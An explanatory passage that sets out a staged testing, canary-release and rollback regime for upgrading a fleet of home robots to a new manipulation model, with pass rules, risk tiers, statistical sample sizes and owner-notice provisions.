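The regime for this fleet combines published parts, and its limits and times are illustrative. Even the fullest public account of release approval, Waymo's, gives no numerical limits. The company can't copy an industry standard either. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that work on driverless cars, and the experts used different criteria to decide when they had tested enough.

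The core is a four-step procedure for updates that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose:

1. Run the new version in shadow mode.
2. Release it to a canary group, either a few robots or a restricted operating domain.
3. Compare it with the old version on success, unsafe actions, response time, human interventions and energy use, separately for each kind of situation.
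4. Promote it or automatically roll it back, according to thresholds set beforehand.

This assumes the company has already tested the model and knows how well the old one performs. A company making its first upgrade has to do that work too, which brings the total to ten steps.

| Step | Purpose | Pass rule | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change record | List what changed and set the risk tier | Every part of the release has a version and an owner | Safety approver | Testing doesn't start |
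| 2. Frozen baseline | Measure the old version | Four weeks of data from every hardware version | Test lead | Measure for longer |
| 3. Regression suite | Repeat past incidents and check existing skills | No safety-critical case gets worse on rerunning | Test lead | Retrain or repair |
| 4. Search for new abilities and hazards | Find what only the new model can do | Engineers have tested or blocked each new ability | Safety approver | Block the ability or hold the release |
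| 5. Monitors, fallback and timing | Check that the safety layer still works with the new model | 150 fallback activations without a failure, and 99% of responses within 80 milliseconds | Safety approver | Repair and repeat the step |
| 6. Real-robot comparison | Compare both versions on hardware | At most one point worse on average, and unsafe actions below 1% in every critical situation | Safety approver | Retrain and return to step 3 |
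| 7. Shadow mode | Compare their choices in real homes | Engineers can explain the 500 riskiest disagreements, and none would break a safety limit | Test lead | Add the cases to the suite and return to step 3 |
| 8. Canary group | Use the model in a few homes | No serious event, and protective stops within the limit | Safety approver | Pause and roll back |
| 9. Wider stages | Find rarer faults | The same rule at each stage | Safety approver | Pause every robot on the new version |
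| 10. Monitoring | Catch late faults and gradual decline | Every measure stays within its limit | Duty engineer can pause, safety approver can restart | Restrict the robots or roll back |

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Qin and colleagues tested a gate and a rollback rule against deliberately damaged models, but only in simulation. Toyota's blind trials show that careful comparison on real robots is practical. The argument for canary groups and wider stages is based on arithmetic and on failures at other companies. The change record and the four-step procedure are proposals, and no trial has shown that the whole sequence reduces injuries.

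### The change record and the risk tier

The change record lists everything that ships together, including weights, firmware, calibration, settings and the version of the training data. It also lists the version to restore if the release goes wrong. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for tracking robot data and policies, produces a similar document. Its software agents recommend whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, and list the evidence, the blocking risks and the approvals required. A human operator must confirm any deployment or rollback.

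Yang and colleagues add an expiry condition to each piece of evidence. A braking test might expire, for example, when the company changes the brake firmware or an incident contradicts the result.

The record also assigns the change to a risk tier, which determines how many of the steps it goes through.

| Tier | What the change can affect | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither movement, sensing nor the choice of task | New spoken phrases | Automatic checks, a short test run and a quick staged release |
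| Medium | Movement or location, in ways that engineers can trace | New charging schedule | Tests of the affected functions, a fixed test set and a canary group |
| High | Learned behaviour, perception, safety functions or the operating domain | New manipulation model | All ten steps |

A change's risk tier depends on its worst plausible effect. If engineers can't trace the effects, the change counts as high risk. The first change of its kind goes up one tier. Engineers can raise the tier of their own change, but only the safety approver can lower it.

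### Measuring the old version first

The company spends four weeks recording how the old version performs in ordinary use. The fleet would work those 560,000 robot-hours anyway, so the recording takes no extra robot time. The team records dropped objects, protective stops, the arm's speed near people and response times. It also measures how much each figure varies from week to week when nothing has changed. It keeps a complete copy of the old version for later comparisons.

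During those weeks the company sends a *null update*, which changes only the version number, to 20 robots. It then sends the update to 1,500, including some with weak Wi-Fi, low batteries or old firmware, and rolls it back. If all 1,500 robots install and reverse it correctly, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 500 installations will fail. A failure rate close to that could still strand 20 robots in the full fleet, so the company arranges for technicians to be available.

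The null update also tests the monitoring. The team compares the 1,500 robots with the rest of the fleet on 20 measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and should get about one false alarm. If the measures are independent, there is a less than 2% chance of four or more. That many alarms would suggest that the comparison is faulty or that restarting a robot temporarily changes its behaviour. Without this check, the team might later blame the new model for an effect of the restart.

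Five laboratory robots run the new model for a week, return to the old one and repeat some of the baseline tests. This checks whether the old software can read files that the new model has written, which a null update can't show. The robots' memories need checking too. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* keeps notes on what its policy can do, and after each update or reversal it marks advice against using the policy as unverified. After a rollback, a home robot's notes may instead overstate what it can do. For example, it may have a note that it can carry wine glasses, which was true only of the new model.

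The company finishes both rehearsals before the new model controls a robot in anyone's home. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends only that engineers test rollback and monitoring before full deployment, by which time canary households have already used the new version.

### The regression suite and the search for new abilities

The regression suite has 300 cases, each based on something that went wrong or on a skill that owners rely on. Because a first upgrade has few past incidents behind it, the team adds owners' complaints, faults from the launch tests and other makers' failures, such as the Roomba update after which some robots couldn't find their docks. The team runs most cases in simulation, 20 times on each version. It runs another 40 on real robots because they involve cloth, liquids or a person-shaped dummy.

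The test suite needs to grow with later upgrades. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* describes a system that retrains each candidate from the original model, so an update can lose a skill that an earlier one added. The system therefore rechecks every skill it has gained so far.

Even a large number of tests can miss the dangerous combinations of conditions. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that meets a wheelchair user in a crowded corridor at night, on a wet floor. A hundred thousand runs in empty daytime corridors wouldn't test that situation. They recommend that the team list such situations beforehand and set a minimum number of tests for each. For the home robot, the list has twelve critical situations, such as a child reaching for the object in the gripper.

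The team then looks for new abilities. It lists 40 tasks, such as opening an oven, a medicine cupboard or a stair gate, and gives each version ten attempts at each task, with harmless props. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of revealing an ability that succeeds 30% of the time, but only a 40% chance of revealing one that succeeds 5% of the time. The team also runs an automated search in simulation for conditions in which the new model fails.

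If the new model can open the stair gate, the safety approver has three options: hold the release, have engineers block the movement in software, or treat gate-opening as a planned ability and test it fully.

### When success stays the same but responses slow down

A hypothetical worked example from Yang and colleagues shows why the fifth step measures timing. A mobile robot with an arm gets a firmware update for its camera. Its task success stays at 96%, but its *99th-percentile response time*, the time within which 99% of responses finish, rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, exceeding the limit of 100.

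A team that looked only at task success would approve this update. But if the robot responds ten times a second, it now misses its limit on average at least once every ten seconds or so. In another of their examples, a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. At those speeds, an extra 56 milliseconds of delay brings the two about 15 centimetres closer before the robot starts to brake.

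Yang and colleagues divide the overrun by the limit, which gives an alarm value of 0.28. They would have the robot restrict its motion or hand over to its safety controller. Without waiting for a collision or a drop in the success rate, the company would freeze the rollout, save the sensor and timing logs, and restore the last validated combination of firmware, model and calibration.

They acknowledge that the alarm stays at zero until the robot crosses the limit, so it would miss a rise in response time from 72 to 99 milliseconds. The home-robot regime therefore requires 99% of responses within 80 milliseconds, although the safety analysis allows 100. A first upgrade needs this wider margin because nobody knows how much slower the new model will run in a hot kitchen than in the laboratory. The team applies similar margins to arm speed and gripping force. These margins add little work, because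 physical measurements take few trials.

In the same step, the team checks the fallback controller, which stops the arm and, if it can, lowers what the gripper is holding. The team triggers it 150 times during different movements. If it works every time, the team can be 95% confident that it works at least 98% of the time. *ARC*, a proposed scheme for authorising robots, sets that level in an example. The team also confirms that the safety layer allows a movement known to be good, so that a layer that blocks every movement can't pass.

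Yang and colleagues suggest a way to shorten this work. For each serious hazard, engineers record whether a barrier, such as a mechanical limit or an independent speed cap, protects people without relying on the learned model. If one does, they recheck it if its sensing, timing or surroundings have changed. If safety depends on the model itself, a new model can invalidate the old evidence.

### The real-robot comparison

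Ten robots run each of 20 household tasks 300 times with each version. Both versions start from the same arrangements, and the evaluators don't know which one they are watching. The new model passes if the team can be 95% confident that its average success rate is at most one percentage point below the old model's. A model as good as the old one has about an 80% chance of passing, and a better one has a higher chance. If the new model looks worse on any single task, the team runs 300 fresh trials of that task with each version and holds the release if the new trials confirm the drop.

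The team also tests the new model in each of the twelve critical situations, with dummies instead of people. An action is unsafe if it breaks a limit on speed, force or distance, whether or not the arm hits anything. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe actions in each situation is below 1%, the team could run 300 trials of each and require no unsafe actions. But a model whose true rate was one in a thousand would pass all twelve situations only about 3% of the time. If the team ran 800 trials of each situation and allowed up to three unsafe actions in each, that model would pass about 90% of the time, and passing would still show with the same confidence that each rate is below 1%.

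A high success rate can't compensate for failing this test. In Yang and colleagues' example, one warehouse model succeeds 94% of the time and another 91%, but the first makes 12 unsafe actions in 1,000 trials and the second makes 2. With a 1% limit on unsafe actions, only the second passes. Yang and colleagues also warn that an average can hide poor performance in particular situations. A robot can succeed 96% of the time overall but only 78% of the time when the light is low and a shelf partly hides the object.

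### Shadow mode and the first homes

The new model then runs in shadow mode on data from 200 homes for two weeks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes software that estimates the risk of each version's proposed action and records the difference. The team reviews the 500 moments when the new model's choice looked riskiest compared with the old model's.

This is harder on home robots, where a small onboard computer may not be able to run two models at once without slowing the one that controls the arm. The robot can instead run the new model on the day's recordings while it charges overnight, but the team then learns nothing about response times. Because the recordings show the inside of people's homes, the company asks those households for separate permission and processes the video on the robot where it can.

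The first 20 robots to use the new model belong to the company's own staff. After two weeks, the company extends the release to 100 robots, most of them in volunteers' homes, for another two weeks. It doesn't choose the robots entirely at random. If a tenth of the fleet has an older gripper, a random group of 20 has a 12% chance of including no robot with that gripper, and the team would then learn nothing about how the new model works with it.

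Any injury, or any contact above the force limit, pauses the release. Less serious events need a numerical limit. If the old version had one protective stop per 100 robot-hours, 100 robots should have about 28 stops in two weeks. A limit of 37 would hold back a new model with the same stop rate about 4% of the time and catch a doubling of the rate more than 99% of the time. A sharp fall in stops also needs an explanation, because the safety layer may no longer be detecting people.

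Owners' interventions are harder to count because when someone presses the stop button, nobody knows what the robot would have done next. Yang and colleagues treat such cases as unresolved. If 500 tasks include 12 interruptions and no known harm, between 0 and 2.4% of the tasks would have ended badly. The team uses the higher figure unless the sensor records resolve these cases.

*ARC* gives an example of a complete pass rule for this stage, written for a robot that delivers meals. It requires at least 400 supervised hours, at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved serious incident. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. But a robot that needed one in that time could have a true rate of up to about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. The company would need 1,200 hours without an intervention to be 95% confident that the robot meets the limit. Together, the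 100 robots work that many hours in six days.

### Wider stages and the full fleet

The release then goes to 400 robots for two weeks and to 1,600 for another two. More ordinary households join at these stages, but homes with small children or frail residents wait until the earlier results are good. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo divides a new release's mileage between cities according to how well it understands each one.

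By the end of these stages, the new model has run for about 59,000 robot-hours. If no serious events have occurred, the company can be 95% confident that they happen less than about once per 20,000 robot-hours. The full fleet works about 20,000 hours a day, so two months of staged release still can't rule out nearly one serious event a day. The company has to rely on verified limits on speed and force for the rest of its confidence.

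The company gives the new model to the remaining robots in batches, but leaves 500, picked at random, on the old version for another four weeks. It needs this group to separate the effects of the upgrade from those of the season. Owners who trust the new model may well give it harder jobs, and Yang and colleagues show with a calculation that a change in use alone can look like a regression. In their example, robots spend more of their time on the hardest kind of task, and overall success falls from 96.2% to 94.3%, even though the success rate for each kind of task stays the same.

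The fleet should have about 200 protective stops a day, enough for a 10% rise to stand out within a week if the numbers varied only by chance. The limits have to be tight enough to catch a change that small, though. Qin and colleagues' rollback rule tolerated a 15% drop in performance, and it didn't trigger in any of the 48 tests in which they damaged models more lightly.

The team also tracks how close each measure is to its limit. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the highest plausible rate of unsafe actions rises from 0.61% to 0.85%, against a limit of 1%, and the 99th-percentile response time rises from 60 to 88 milliseconds, against a limit of 100. Both measures still pass, but the increases are a reason to test again.

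An approval can also lapse without any new software. In another example, a robot must keep 1.90 metres from an approaching person. After its brakes weaken, its reactions slow and its sensor readings become less certain, the required distance rises to 2.86 metres. If the robot still uses the original figure, it will come too close.

### Who approves, and what they record

The safety approver didn't help build the model, doesn't report to the people who did and doesn't earn a bonus for launching on time. For high-risk changes, an assessor from outside the company also sees the raw results. Waymo's independent reviewers all work for Waymo, although Favarò and colleagues describe two layers of them, with one team building the safety case and another reviewer checking it for bias.

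Yang and colleagues want exactly one person to have the final say on each safety-critical decision, and at least one other role to be responsible for carrying it out. In this regime, the duty engineer can pause a release at any hour without asking anyone, but only the safety approver can restart it.

The team writes down every limit before it sees the first result. Some limits, such as the response time that leaves enough distance to brake, come from a safety analysis. Others, such as the normal number of protective stops, come from the baseline. Yang and colleagues warn against relaxing limits from the safety analysis to silence an annoying alarm. Their rules require a recorded decision by the person who accepts the remaining risk before any safety limit is relaxed, but make it easier to tighten one.

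In a first upgrade, many limits rest on only four weeks of data. Waymo usually introduces a new criterion as information before it counts formally towards a release decision. The home-robot company can do the same with its less certain measures, so that crossing one of their limits leads to a review. Crossing a limit from the safety analysis stops the release.

For each serious event, the robot saves the time, the sensor readings, its estimate of the scene, the movement the model proposed, the movement the safety layer allowed and the version of every component. Before release, the team picks some test events and tries to reconstruct them from these records alone. Yang and colleagues would block the release over a missing record, even if the robot performed well.

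### Notice to owners and the right to decline

Two weeks before a robot gets the new model, its owner receives a one-page notice explaining what new things the robot will be able to do, how its movements near people will change, how to stop it and how to decline the upgrade. The notice has to describe new abilities specifically, as in "The robot can now open unlocked cupboards" rather than "Improved manipulation".

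An owner who declines the upgrade keeps the old version, with security fixes, for a year. If 5% decline, the company has 500 robots on the old version and has to test every security fix on both versions. This costs money, but withholding the fixes would force people to accept the upgrade.

The right to decline has to be narrower for safety repairs, because the owner isn't the only person at risk. If the old version can crush a child's fingers, an owner who refuses the repair can keep the robot but loses the use of its arm. The owner also can't consent for visitors. Yang and colleagues would involve caregivers, visiting family and bystanders, as well as residents, in the review of a robot for assisted living. A home-robot company can at least include these people in its trials and give the robot a stop command that anyone in the room can use.

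### The fast lane for urgent fixes

Some fixes can't wait fifteen weeks. If attackers are taking over robots, or a fault is injuring people, the company first tries to contain the problem by disabling the affected function, parking the robots or rolling back. A fix can then go through a *fast lane*, which takes about a day. It can skip shadow mode, the long comparison and the two-week stages. It may never skip these:

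- a change record and approval by the safety approver on duty and a second person
- the automatic tests that every release has to pass
- starting, stopping and braking tests on every hardware version
- a small first group, even if only for a few hours
- a rehearsed way back to the previous version

The fix contains only the repair, and a retrained model can't use the fast lane. The first group of 500 robots runs the fix for four hours, which gives about 170 robot-hours. That would almost certainly reveal a fault that stops robots from starting, and has about an 80% chance of revealing one that occurs once per 100 robot-hours. The team completes the skipped tests within two weeks or withdraws the fix.

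An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows how an urgent fix can go wrong. On 5 December 2025, engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. According to Cloudflare (2025), they released the main change gradually. When they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it, they switched the tool off through a system that reaches the whole network within seconds. This triggered an old bug that, for about 25 minutes, affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

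The engineers followed an established procedure for the switch, which they had used several times but never on this type of rule. A robot company could make the same mistake if it tested an arm-disabling command on resting robots but not on one holding a pan of hot water. The rehearsal has to cover the states that robots will be in when the command is used.

Another rapid change had caused a longer outage in November, and Cloudflare hadn't finished its improvements when the second outage happened. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's plan puts configuration changes through the same staged checks and automatic rollback as software. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. The home-robot regime has the same rule, so maps, speed settings and lists of forbidden areas also need a change record, a tier and a first group.

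### Time, robot-hours and a cheaper route

The full regime is slow, and most of that time is spent on use in homes. The estimates below assume two-minute trials and ten laboratory robots that work eight hours a day.

| Step | New manipulation model: time | Robot-hours | New spoken phrases: time | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change record | 2 working days | 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| Baseline and null update | 4 weeks, alongside the laboratory tests | No extra | Already done | 0 |
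| Regression suite | 3 working days | 27 | 2 hours, in simulation | 0 |
| Search for new abilities and hazards | 5 working days | 27 | Not needed | 0 |
| Monitors, fallback, timing and rollback | 5 working days | 217 | 1 hour | 3 |
| Real-robot comparison | 10 working days | 740 | Not needed | 0 |
| Shadow mode | 2 weeks | 5,600 | Not needed | 0 |
| Canary group | 4 weeks | 3,360 | 1 day | 200 |
| Wider stages | 4 weeks | 56,000 | 1 day | 4,000 |
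| Total before full release | About 15 weeks | About 66,000 | About 3 days | About 4,200 |

Only about 1,000 of the 66,000 robot-hours are laboratory work. The rest is ordinary housework that the robots would have done anyway. The main drawback is delay. If the new model would prevent one injury a month across the fleet, a fifteen-week delay would allow up to three or four injuries, and the company should consider shorter stages. If the only benefit is fewer broken dishes, the company can keep the full schedule. Later models will be quicker to release because the company will already have a baseline and a tested rollback, and can start with a larger group.

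The new spoken phrases need far less testing because they can't change how the arm moves. *Continuous Integration and Deployment in Manufacturing Process Design* (Hader, Tekin and Schlund, 2026) describes a working example of a testing process for a robot arm that helps a worker mount ski bindings. Whenever an engineer changes the arm's program, a server compares the robot's safety settings with an approved copy and runs the program in simulation to check that the arm stays out of forbidden zones. The worker does a test run before using the new program. The example shows that the server's checks can be automatic, but Hader and colleagues don't measure how many faults those checks miss.

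For the phrases, the company checks the safety settings in the same way, runs the fixed test set in simulation and tries the release for an hour on each of its three hardware versions. Someone listens during those hours, because a louder voice could drown out the robot's warning tone. The release goes to 100 robots for a day, then to 2,000 for another day, and then to the full fleet. Even a change this small goes to a first group, in case an engineer has put it in the wrong tier.
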